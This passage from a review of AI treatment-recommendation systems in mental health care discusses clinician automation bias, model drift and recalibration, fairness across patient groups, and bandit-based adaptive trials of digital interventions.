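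The scores measure agreement with five experts from the northeastern United States, and no real patient took the drugs. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid with gift cards, so some participants may have answered carelessly, which would make all differences look smaller. Careless answers might also explain the odd finding that clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity, and that greater familiarity went with lower accuracy.

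### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Primary care doctors seem easier to persuade, at least when the AI recommends treatment. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, gave 420 US doctors a case of possible depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The doctors first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral, then saw an AI recommendation and made a final decision. Among those who had been against treatment, 66.7 percent changed their minds when the AI recommended it, compared with 18.2 percent when the AI agreed with them. Among those who had favored treatment, 21.6 percent changed their minds when the AI recommended against it. A longer description of the AI made no difference.

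The cases had no right answer, so the experiment could measure how recommendations influenced doctors but not whether they led to errors. Still, it suggests that doctors would correct a system less often when it recommends too much treatment than when it recommends too little. Ryan and colleagues think fear of liability may play a part, because a doctor may feel more exposed after declining to act on a recommendation than after acting without one.

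Other recent experiments used cases with known right answers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5 percent of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0 percent when it did not. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. Specialists may do better, as the same article cites a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed it more when it was correct.

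Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A treatment model that works well at first but becomes less accurate as it ages could mislead its users in the same way, though psychiatrists would find the mistakes much harder to spot because outcomes take weeks to appear.

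Seeing outcomes may not be enough for doctors to notice an AI system's mistake either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system labeled some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a drug, although all the patients responded to it equally. Doctors could see each patient's response, yet most gave more doses to the patients labeled highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective for them. Their attitude to AI made no difference.

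Supporting evidence can make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a physician was wrong and the model right, a citation in the model's answer raised the physician's chance of accepting the correction from 34 to 77 percent. But when the physician was right and the model wrong, a citation cut the physician's chance of resisting the bad advice from 92 to 35 percent.

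### What a useful override requires

An override is most likely to help when the clinician has information that the model lacks. A Trier therapist may have just heard that a patient's partner has moved out, or a prescriber may know that a patient stopped a similar drug years ago because of a rash. Overrides based on information the model already uses are harder to justify. A clinician who chooses more intensive therapy than StratCare recommends because the patient's PHQ-9 score is high is counting that score twice. Software could help by listing which information the model used and which it did not.

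Clinicians also need time to use predictions. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, asked 22 physicians to choose an antidepressant before and after seeing simulated predictions of remission and side effects. With predictions alone, the physicians spent almost seven minutes per case on average. They spent about six when they could set the weight of each outcome themselves, and a little over five when experts had set the weights. Many appointments are too short for this. The physicians changed their first choice most often when they set the weights themselves (6 of 18 choices, against 3 of 19 with the experts' weights), but these numbers are small. One psychiatrist objected to the experts' weights, saying that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing".

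Therapists should also see how uncertain a recommendation is. A therapist who sees that two strategies did almost equally well among similar patients can choose freely between them. Hiding doubtful advice instead is not safe. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate predictions lowered their accuracy to 50 percent, and withholding those predictions raised it only to 55 percent. Clinicians also became more likely to leave patients who needed treatment without it, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls such mistakes omission errors, as opposed to commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice.

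Finally, someone has to record what clinicians do with recommendations, because their own accounts are unreliable. In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, two thirds of the doctors who had opposed treatment switched when the AI recommended it, but only 26.7 percent said they would have decided differently without the AI. Physicians in the study by Kleinerman and colleagues instead overstated the tool's influence. With their own weights, 59.1 percent said they had changed their choice, almost twice the recorded rate. A useful record would include the clinician's choice before seeing the advice, the recommendation and the version of the model that produced it, the final choice, and the reason for any difference. StratCare-2 will collect the reasons.

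### When overriding makes things worse

These conditions do not guarantee that an override improves the decision. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who saw the recommendations scored 0.356, but they would have scored 0.667 if they had always taken the top one. The physicians who worked with the language model also rejected about 36 percent of the advice that would have fixed their mistakes.

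Even a clinician who is good at spotting errors can do more harm than good by overriding recommendations. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. The clinician overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones, and finds a better treatment in 6 of the 10 cases where the overridden advice was wrong. That helps 6 patients and harms 8. If the model improves so that 90 recommendations are right, the same habits help 3 patients and harm 9. Clinicians therefore have to be more selective as the model improves. Overriding may still be worthwhile if it catches dangerous errors, since preventing one serious drug interaction may outweigh several slightly worse treatment choices.

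The evidence against overriding also has weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues designed the recommendations to be right two thirds of the time by the experts' standard, and no real system for choosing antidepressants has shown that accuracy. The experts' standard is also doubtful. In a study of language-model *clinical decision support for pharmacologic management* of treatment-resistant depression, community clinicians picked an expert panel's best treatment in 13.2 percent of cases, and a second group of experts did so in only 6.4 percent. If experts agree this little, a clinician who departs from their consensus has not necessarily made a mistake.

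Researchers can only tell whether overrides help from patients' outcomes, but comparing patients whose clinicians overrode the recommendation with the rest would repeat the problem of the Trier trial. Instead, researchers could ask clinicians to choose a treatment before seeing the recommendation. If the clinician's choice differs from the recommended treatment, and both are safe and acceptable to the patient, researchers could randomly assign the patient to one of them. Such a trial would need many patients.

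## Self-harm and therapy-completion models followed over time

Researchers have tested some models that predict suicide attempts, or whether a patient will finish a course of therapy, on patients seen up to ten years after those in the training data. These models do not choose treatments, but the tests are useful evidence of how well clinical models perform over time. No treatment recommendation system in mental health care seems to have been tested over such a long period.

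### Self-harm models that kept working

A US model trained on mental health visits from 2009 to mid-2015 estimates the risk that a patient will harm themselves, fatally or not, in the 90 days after a visit. Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) applied it unchanged to about 13.1 million specialist visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four large health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.840 to 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally, and its calibration was similar. The researchers also trained a new model for each calendar year, choosing from 311 possible predictors. The AUCs of these models ranged from 0.790 to 0.853, so retraining brought no gain.

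In October 2015, US health care moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which replaced the diagnosis codes that suicide risk models use as inputs. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (2021) tested models built on 2009–2015 records from seven health systems on later visits, up to 2017. The models for suicide attempts had AUCs of 0.86, about the same as before. For suicide deaths, AUCs fell from 0.86 to 0.81 for specialist visits and from 0.83 to 0.80 for general medical visits. Drift is one possible cause. Another is overfitting, since suicide deaths are so rare (the later data contained only 356) that the original models had few to learn from.

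The attempt models also overestimated risk for the specialist visits with the highest scores, an error that the AUC does not measure. The average forecast for these visits was a 17.4 percent risk, but an attempt followed only 12.0 percent of them. Forecasts for the other visits were close to the observed rates, which is why the researchers describe the models as well calibrated. The overestimate still matters because a clinic would contact the highest-scoring patients first.

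The health systems had not yet put these models into use, so the later data could not reflect clinicians' reactions to the forecasts.

### Mixed results in online therapy

*Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* (Sapkota, Dear and colleagues, 2026) tests two models in a public service in Saskatchewan, Canada, that offers a therapist-supported, five-lesson online course for depression and anxiety. One model predicts who will complete all five lessons, and the other predicts who will drop out after one lesson at most. Both use only what clients report before starting, such as age, education, ethnicity and whether their PHQ-9 score is at least 10. The researchers built the models on 6,495 clients from 2013 to 2021 and tested them, unchanged, on 2,547 clients from 2022 to 2024.

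| | Completing all lessons | Dropping out early |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, 2013–2021 | 0.624 | 0.643 |
| AUC, 2022–2024 | 0.643 | 0.601 |
| Average forecast, 2022–2024 | 66.9% | 5.9% |
| Observed, 2022–2024 | 62.4% | 6.9% |
| Calibration slope (ideal value 1) | 1.06 | 0.60 |

The completion model ranked clients as well as before, though never very well, and was slightly too optimistic. The dropout model became weaker. Its slope of 0.60 means that real differences in risk between clients, measured in log-odds, were only about 60 percent as large as it predicted. Among the fifth of clients with the highest forecasts, 11.6 percent dropped out early, so a service that phoned 100 of them to offer help would reach about 12 early dropouts.

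The dropout model may not have worsened over time. The earlier AUC of 0.643 was measured on the clients used to train the model, so it is probably too high. The 95 percent interval for the later AUC, 0.556 to 0.645, also just includes the earlier value. Overfitting, chance and drift could all have contributed to the apparent decline.

Answers given before treatment may contain little information about who will drop out. In *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, none of the characteristics measured at the start predicted dropout. How long patients took over the first module and how many sleep diary entries they sent in the first week were better predictors.

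### What changes in the records

Drift can start with a change in the mix of patients. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026), in *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, studied a Turkish hospital service in which child psychiatrists see patients referred by other departments. The share of referrals from the anesthesiology outpatient clinic rose from 0.4 percent in 2013–2019 to 17.7 percent in 2022–2025, while the share from pediatric intensive care halved. The psychiatrists' decisions also changed, with psychosocial measures recorded for 24.6 percent of patients in the earlier period and 10.5 percent in the later one.

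The researchers trained six models on 447 patients from the earlier period and tested them on 209 later patients. Each model uses the referral note and the patient's age, sex and referring department to predict whether the psychiatrist will record a certain kind of decision.

| Decision | AUC in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|
| Safety measures or place of care | 0.78 |
| Coordination with the medical team | 0.77 |
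| Medication | 0.66 |
| Follow-up | 0.65 |
| Further assessment | 0.59 |
| Psychosocial measures | 0.53 |

The last model was barely better than guessing, but only about 22 later patients had psychosocial measures on record, and the interval for its AUC was 0.40 to 0.67. These models are closer to treatment choice than the self-harm models, but they predict the decisions psychiatrists recorded rather than what would have helped the child. A system that learned to imitate such decisions would also learn the habits of the clinicians who worked there at the time.

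Diagnostic coding and questionnaire use also change over time. In the US records behind the suicide models, the share of specialist visits by patients with an anxiety diagnosis in the past five years rose from 62 to 80 percent, and the share with a personality disorder diagnosis from 6 to 16 percent. The share with a recent answer to the PHQ-9 question on suicidal thoughts rose from 20 to 48 percent. When few patients fill in a form, having a score on file may itself be a sign that a clinician was worried, but it no longer is once nearly everyone fills it in. Simon and colleagues found that their models for later years selected questionnaire data more often, as the forms became more common.

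In Saskatchewan, clients filled in symptom forms with each lesson until 2019 and weekly from 2020. Therapy completion fell from 70.9 percent under the old schedule to 60.0 percent under the new one. The pandemic also began in 2020, so the schedule may have had little to do with the drop.

Models that read clinicians' notes also depend on how clinicians write. *Lexical stability of psychiatric clinical notes from electronic health records* (Hansen, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2023) examined 14.8 million notes on 129,570 patients in one Danish region from 2011 to 2021. It tracked note length, readability, sentence structure, the mix of note types and the use of 309 words for symptoms. A statistical method for finding abrupt changes flagged only 17 of 2,988 data points, which is encouraging for building models on such text.

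One of the changes could still have broken a model. A note type called "Conclusion" fell from 2.7 to 0.3 percent of all notes in 2020 because administrators had introduced a replacement called "Evaluation/conclusion". The researchers found no documentation of the switch and learned the reason by asking the office that runs the record system. A model that relied on the old label would have found almost no notes, possibly without producing an error message. Notes also grew steadily longer over the decade, but the method missed this because it detects sudden breaks rather than gradual trends.

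Finally, the available treatments change. During the pandemic, phone consultations rose from 2.5 to 3.9 percent of the Danish notes. A model trained on face-to-face therapy may be wrong about therapy by phone, and a locked model cannot recommend a drug newer than its training data. Aifred's network, for example, was trained on studies that ended in 2016.

### Good rankings with the wrong probabilities

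Calibration often fails while discrimination holds up. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of US high school students, using 14 questions on topics such as bullying, sleep and drug use. The score estimates the probability that a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year, not the risk of a future attempt. The researchers applied it unchanged to four later surveys.

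| Survey | AUC | Reported attempts as a share of the number predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.860 | 83% |
| 2019 | 0.856 | 92% |
| 2021 | 0.852 | 102% |
| 2023 | 0.860 | 90% |

The AUC changed little from its 2015 value of 0.859, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys. Some of the change may be due to differences in who took part, since the response rate fell from 60 percent in 2015 to 35 percent in 2023.

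To see what such an error does in a clinic, suppose that a model's forecasts of recovery average 50 percent and only 42 percent of patients recover. The usual repair works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The correction is

ln(0.42 ÷ 0.58) − ln(0.50 ÷ 0.50) = −0.32 − 0 = −0.32

The clinic adds −0.32 to the log-odds of every forecast and converts the result back to a probability. (If forecasts vary a lot between patients, the exact correction is slightly different, and software estimates it from the data.)

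| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 45% | 37% |
| 48% | 40% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 70% | 63% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. Suppose the clinic offers extra support to anyone with less than a 40 percent chance of recovery. Patients with an original forecast between 40 and 48 percent have a true chance below 40 percent, so they should get that support, but without the correction they don't. If many patients have forecasts in that range, the clinic makes many mistakes even though the model's AUC looks fine.

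Overestimating suicide risk can also do harm, because it can lead to needless monitoring or hospital stays, as Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model*. They tested OxSATS, a Swedish model, on 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after harming themselves. It ranked their risk fairly well (0.73 on a measure similar to the AUC), but the number of suicides was only about 56 percent of what it had predicted. The English data came from a different country as well as different years, and lacked one of the model's inputs.

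### When drift reverses a recommendation

A model whose forecasts are wrong by the same amount for both treatments still recommends the right one, as with models moved from one trial to another. Drift is more dangerous when it affects the forecasts for only one treatment. In this invented example, a model recommends whichever treatment has the higher predicted chance of recovery for one type of patient.

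| Situation | Recovery on A | Recovery on B | Better treatment | Model recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the model learned | 55% | 50% | A | A |
| Both treatments now do 8 points worse | 47% | 42% | A | A |
| Only A does 8 points worse | 47% | 50% | B | A |

A worsening economy might affect both treatments equally. But if treatment A is a talking therapy and its most experienced therapists have left, only A does worse, and the advice becomes wrong.

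Ordinary recalibration would not fix this. Suppose half of these patients receive treatment A and half receive B. Their average recovery rate has fallen from 52.5 to 48.5 percent, so applying the same correction to both forecasts lowers them to about 51 percent for A and 46 percent for B. The average forecast now matches the average outcome, but the model still recommends A, the worse treatment.

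A service therefore needs to compare forecasts with outcomes separately for each treatment. Even then, confounding by indication could distort the comparison, for example if clinicians have started sending their most severely ill patients to treatment A.

The good results for US self-harm models are only partly reassuring. They show that a ranking of patients by risk can stay accurate for years, but not whether an estimate of the difference between two treatments would stay accurate as long.

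### What to monitor

Ma and colleagues recommend checking a score whenever new survey data arrive and after any change in how people collect the data. A clinic could follow the same rule, using patients whose outcomes are known and whom nobody has used to adjust the model. Several statistics are useful because each one picks up a different fault:

- The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the number predicted. In the recovery example it is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84.
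- The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. It is −0.32 in the example and should be 0.
- The calibration slope shows whether forecasts are too extreme (below 1) or too cautious (above 1).
- The AUC shows whether the model still ranks patients correctly.
- The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so it reflects both ranking and calibration.

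A Brier score is only meaningful when compared with a baseline. The Saskatchewan dropout model scored 0.064, where 0 is perfect, but giving every client the same 6.9 percent risk would also have scored about 0.064.

Small services will struggle to detect drift. If a model predicts 50 percent recovery and 42 of 100 patients recover, the shortfall is 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 patients and the same recovery rate, it would be 3.2, which is hard to dismiss. A service that wants to check two treatments separately needs about that many patients on each. Very large services, however, will detect errors too small to matter. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest deciding beforehand how large an error is acceptable for the decision at hand, and treating a statistical alarm as a reason to investigate rather than an automatic trigger for an update.

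### Recalibrating or refitting

The right way to repair a model depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In level drift, overall risk rises or falls but the predictors keep their relative importance, so a new baseline is enough. In structural drift, the predictors' weights change and have to be re-estimated. In that study, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods, but the model as a whole showed only level drift because the changes partly canceled out. Something similar might explain why self-harm models kept working despite large changes in coding, though nobody seems to have tested this.

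Refitting sounds more thorough, but it needs far more data. Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of update on each later survey, repeating the experiment 50 times with different students. They counted a score as closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 new records, the results across the four surveys were:

| Update | What it re-estimates | Runs with close calibration | Typical AUC |
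|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | One number | 76–88% | 0.850–0.859 |
| Intercept and slope | Two numbers | 66–84% | 0.848–0.857 |
| Full refit | Every weight | 22–70% | 0.842–0.847 |

With 250 new records, which typically included only 19 to 27 students who reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. With 2,000 records, changing the intercept alone gave close calibration in at least 92 percent of runs. Only one of three models trained on the survey just before the one they were tested on was closely calibrated, so using a newer model did not reliably help either. In 2021, when the old score was still accurate, updating it mostly added random error. These figures apply to one score with 14 questions, and a service with tens of thousands of new outcomes might well gain from refitting.

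Recalibration has also worked in live use. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model that predicted suicide attempts in the background at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, without showing clinicians the results. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients. The predictions were poorly calibrated in the first five months, so the team used data from those months to recalibrate them, and calibration was acceptable in the next five. The early miscalibration was probably due more to the training data than to the model's age. About one in five people in that data had attempted suicide, compared with roughly one attempt per 900 predictions in the hospital.

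Walsh and colleagues tested their correction on later patients, which is important. Lagerberg and colleagues report a perfect observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 after recalibration, but they appear to have made and checked the correction on the same patients, which almost guarantees that result.

Recalibration also helped in other new settings. *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model* found that a civilian model still ranked US Navy patients consistently but was poorly calibrated. Recalibration fixed this, and further updating added little. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* also reports good results after recalibration. However, recalibration adjusts predicted probabilities without improving a poor ranking, so it would not have raised the AUC of 0.54 for suicide attempts in Vanderbilt's psychiatric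 settings.

### ADAPT: preparing for drift in advance

Instead of waiting for a model to fail, developers can try to build one that ages slowly. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method called ADAPT, which has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Treat mixtures of these models as possible futures, and discard the mixtures that predict poorly on held-back patients from the current year.
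3. Choose the model whose worst result across the remaining futures is as good as possible.

Suppose a diagnosis had a weight of 0.8 under the old coding system and has one of 0.4 now. ADAPT searches the weights between the two, drops those that no longer fit current patients, and might choose 0.5. A weight of 0.5 is slightly worse than 0.4 if nothing changes, but safer if the old pattern partly returns. The method needs the weights from earlier years but not the patient records from those years, which helps with privacy.

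The team tested ADAPT on forecasts of suicide attempts within a year, using records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston. They measured aging by how much of its advantage over random guessing a model had lost. Guessing has an AUC of 0.50, so if a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an older one has 0.77 on the same patients, the older one has lost 0.03 of a 0.30 advantage, or 10 percent.

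| Method | Average AUC, same year | Loss after 8 years | Average AUC on 2020 patients, models from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% | 0.881 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.846 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% | 0.829 |
| Worst case over all past years | 0.730 | 5.2% | 0.808 |

The performance of the method in the last row fell the least because it was poor from the start. The method is designed to handle every past pattern, including obsolete ones, which makes its predictions worse. ADAPT also did best when the researchers tested the Boston models on patients from 2020 in Duke University's health system, with an average AUC of 0.800 compared with 0.771 for pooled data.

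These losses seem to conflict with the stability that Simon and colleagues found. Differences in data may explain part of this. The single-year Boston models were trained on far less data than a model built on six years of visits in several health systems, and their weights varied much more from year to year. But the pooled Boston models also got worse over time, so drift probably differs between health systems.

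ADAPT assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, and Xiong and colleagues accept that something like a new pandemic would require other measures. They evaluated it only by AUC and trained it on data with 20 comparison patients for every suicide attempt. Twenty is probably far too few to reflect real rates, so ADAPT's probabilities would need recalibration before use.

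### Repairing the average but not each group

An update can make a model right on average but worse for some patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier recovery example belong to a majority group with a 40 percent recovery rate, and the other 100 belong to a minority group with a 60 percent rate. Overall, 42 percent recover. The model predicts 50 percent for everyone, which is 10 points too high for the majority and 10 points too low for the minority. After the correction of −0.32, it predicts 42 percent for everyone, so its error shrinks to 2 points for the majority but grows to 18 for the minority.

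Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for this kind of problem, which they call fairness drift, in 1.74 million operations on US veterans. Their models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, not mental health outcomes, but few studies have followed separate groups for so long. The researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them every three months from 2014 to 2023. They used an automatic detector to find worsening calibration across all patients. When it found any, they used a statistical test to choose between keeping the model and recalibrating it in various ways, preferring the smallest change that would help. This process updated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

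The effects varied by patient group and model. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but fell further for Black patients. The updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Gaps in accuracy between men and women also grew in all three original models. Updating returned the gap nearly to its starting size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the death model and had no clear effect on it in the pneumonia model.

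Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. The updates mainly helped men, who accounted for 91 percent of operations, and left a larger gap than there would have been without them. Judged only by that gap, the model without updates looks fairer, although its calibration was worse for men and no better for women. A service should therefore check the error in each group as well as the difference between groups.

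Mental health services may not have enough patients to check whether a correction works for each group. In Saskatchewan, Indigenous clients were less likely to complete the course than white clients with otherwise similar characteristics, and this association was somewhat stronger in 2022–2024 than in the two years before. Forecasts corrected in the same way for all clients could still overestimate Indigenous clients' chances of completing it. The data include only 521 Indigenous clients over 11 years, an average of fewer than 50 a year, so the service would have to combine several years of data or work with other services to check this.

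## Systems that keep learning from the patients they advise

A continually learning model changes as new outcomes arrive, whereas the models in the previous section changed only when someone updated them. The treatments it selects determine which outcomes it can learn from. Researchers have tested such systems mainly in low-risk programs, such as phone apps and text messages, where the software assigns help directly and no clinician reviews each selection. The same problems could arise in software that recommends drugs or therapy.

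### How a bandit algorithm chooses

In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, receives a score for each result and shifts toward the actions that score well. Its simplest form is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the plays between the one that has paid best so far and the others, one of which may be better. With treatments, the steps are:

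1. Estimate the average outcome of each option from the patients treated so far.
2. Give most new patients the option with the best estimate.
3. Give some patients the other options, so that those estimates keep improving too.
4. Add the new outcomes and start again.

A contextual bandit makes different estimates for different kinds of patients, so it learns a treatment rule instead of a single winner.

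Bandit methods differ mainly in the third step. Some reserve a share of patients for random assignment. Others use an upper confidence bound, which gives each option a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated improvement + k × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose k is 2. Mindfulness exercises have lowered distress by an estimated 10 points with a standard error of 2, and physical activity has lowered it by 9 points with a standard error of 3. The scores are 14 and 15, so the next patients get physical activity. If its estimate stays at 9 while the standard error shrinks to 1.5, its score falls to 12 and the algorithm goes back to mindfulness.

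### The Vibe Up trial

Vibe Up, an Australian trial, used this method to assign distressed college students to brief phone programs. *Protocol for a bandit-based response adaptive trial* (Huckvale, Hoon and colleagues, 2023) described the plan, and *Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress* (Newby, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Each student spent two weeks on mindfulness, physical activity, sleep hygiene (habits that help people sleep) or a control program that only asked about their mood. The outcome was the change in score on the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress scored from 0 to 126, where higher is worse.

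The trial ran as 12 mini-trials between November 2021 and February 2023. The first assigned students equally to the four programs. After each mini-trial, the algorithm updated its estimates and used them to assign the next group. The only patient characteristic it used was how distressed the student was at the start.

Of 1,394 students assigned to a program, 1,282 completed the questionnaire afterward. The table shows the number of students in each program and the program's effect compared with the control, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

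| Distress at the start | Physical activity | Mindfulness | Sleep hygiene | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.58* (161 students) | 0.34 (72) | 0.47* (224) | 37 students |
| Moderate | 0.45 (65) | 0.47 (201) | 0.39 (146) | 27 students |
| Severe | 0.62* (79) | 0.53* (180) | 0.12 (61) | 29 students |

Newby and colleagues call physical activity the most effective program for mild and severe distress. But it beat the second-best program by only 0.11 for mild distress and 0.09 for severe distress, differences that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, the algorithm assigned more students to the second-best program than to physical activity. The clearest finding is that sleep hygiene helped severely distressed students less than the other two programs did. Physical activity was the best program, or within 0.02 of the best, at every level of distress, so offering it to everyone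 who could exercise safely might work as well as matching programs to students.

The algorithm benefited the participants by assigning only 93 students to the control program, where students improved much less. Equal assignment would have put about 320 there. Newby and colleagues acknowledge that the design also reduced the trial's power to detect differences. All three programs seemed to help moderately distressed students, but with only 27 controls in that group, none of the effects was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

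They also estimate that an ordinary trial would have needed 1,752 students to detect a difference of 0.41, the smallest significant effect in Vibe Up. That figure fits a calculation that gives each comparison the usual 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference. By the same calculation, the Vibe Up comparison that found the 0.41 difference, between groups of 180 and 61 students, had only about a 55 percent chance of detecting it. Part of the apparent reduction in the number of students needed therefore comes from accepting a higher risk of missing real differences.

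It is also unclear how the algorithm assigned students. The protocol says that after the first mini-trial it would assign them deterministically, so that two students with the same score would get the same program. Newby and colleagues instead describe assignment probabilities and weight students by the inverse of these probabilities. Such weights cannot correct a comparison if some students had no chance of getting one of the programs. The team may have changed the method or calculated the probabilities within each severity group. If they calculated them within groups, the students in each program could have differed somewhat from the start. For example, mildly distressed students had an average score of 27.4 just before the control program and 33.6 just before the physical activity program. The pattern of results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for these scores.

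Students knew which program they were given, and the main results cover only the two weeks of use. A follow-on pilot, ANZCTR's *The Vibe Up Precision* (2025), aims to predict students' responses from smartphone and smartwatch data.

### Did the learning itself help?

Vibe Up had no comparison group in which assignment stayed equal, so it cannot show directly what the algorithm added. StayWell, a text-messaging trial, comes closer. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) randomized US adults to three groups for 60 days. One group received daily tips chosen by a learning algorithm, another received randomly chosen tips, and a control group received only questions about mood. The analysis covers 1,121 people.

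Depression scores fell by 25 percent and anxiety scores by 24 percent across the whole sample, with no significant differences between the groups. The control group answered the mood questions more often than the other groups, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. An exploratory analysis suggested that the algorithm helped people with milder depression, but this needs to be tested in a new study.

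The algorithm may have personalized very little. Each day it chose one of six types of tip, or no tip, and one of three times of day, for a total of 21 combinations. It had at most 60 daily mood ratings per person to learn from. On average, participants received 8.0 to 8.4 messages of each type in the algorithm group and 8.1 to 8.5 in the random group, with individual counts ranging from 1 to 18 in both. If the algorithm had found that someone did best with one type of tip, that person should have received far more than 18 of them. It could still have chosen better days or times, but the trial provides little evidence about how well strong personalization would work.

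The DIAMANTE trial, by some of the same researchers, had used a similar design to encourage physical activity. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) reported its main results in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*. According to a secondary analysis, *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, DIAMANTE, too, compared messages chosen by an algorithm with random messages and a control group, over six months. Without the random group, researchers could not tell whether any benefit came from the algorithm's choices or simply from receiving messages.

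A trial led by John Piette at the University of Michigan lacked such a comparison. It tested a learning system for CBT with 278 people who had chronic pain. The protocol, *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, describes software that used patients' daily feedback and step counts to choose between a full phone session, a 15-minute call and an automated call. The other group received the standard ten phone sessions with a therapist.

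The learning system used less than half as much therapist time, and its results for pain-related disability were no worse by the trial's criterion. Healio (2022) reports that twice as many of its patients had a clinically meaningful improvement after six months. This is the most promising result among these trials, since therapists are scarce. But the trial did not test a fixed schedule of shorter calls. Many patients may not need ten full sessions, and if so, a service could save much of the time without a learning system.

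### When an unlucky start sticks

A system that favors the treatment that looks better so far collects little data on the others, so an early mistake can last. Suppose drugs A and B each help 50 percent of patients. In the first 40 patients, 8 of 20 respond to A and 11 of 20 respond to B. A gap of three or more responses in either direction would occur by chance about 43 percent of the time.

The system now estimates response rates of 40 percent for A and 55 percent for B, and it sends 95 percent of patients to B. The table shows the average result for this policy and three others after 400 more patients.

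| New patients sent to A | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Apparent advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 50.2% | 10.2 points |
| 5% (20 patients) | 45.0% | 50.3% | 5.3 points |
| 20% (80 patients) | 48.0% | 50.3% | 2.3 points |
| 50% (200 patients) | 49.1% | 50.5% | 1.4 points |

Because B keeps getting patients, new results soon correct the overestimate from its lucky start. Few patients take A, so its estimate remains too low after its unlucky start. If the system never uses A again, that estimate will stay at 40 percent however many patients the service treats.

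When the drugs are equally good, sending patients to B does no harm in itself, although the service might wrongly stop offering A. The mistake is more serious if A is better. If A helps 55 percent of patients and B helps 50 percent, A would still trail by three or more responses in about 13 percent of such early samples. After the start described above, A's estimate would on average catch up with B's after 120 more patients with equal assignment, after about 230 if 20 percent got A, and after about 830 if 5 percent did. If the system made separate estimates for a group that includes one in ten patients, the whole service would have to treat about 8,300 patients in the 5 percent case before A's estimate for that group caught up.

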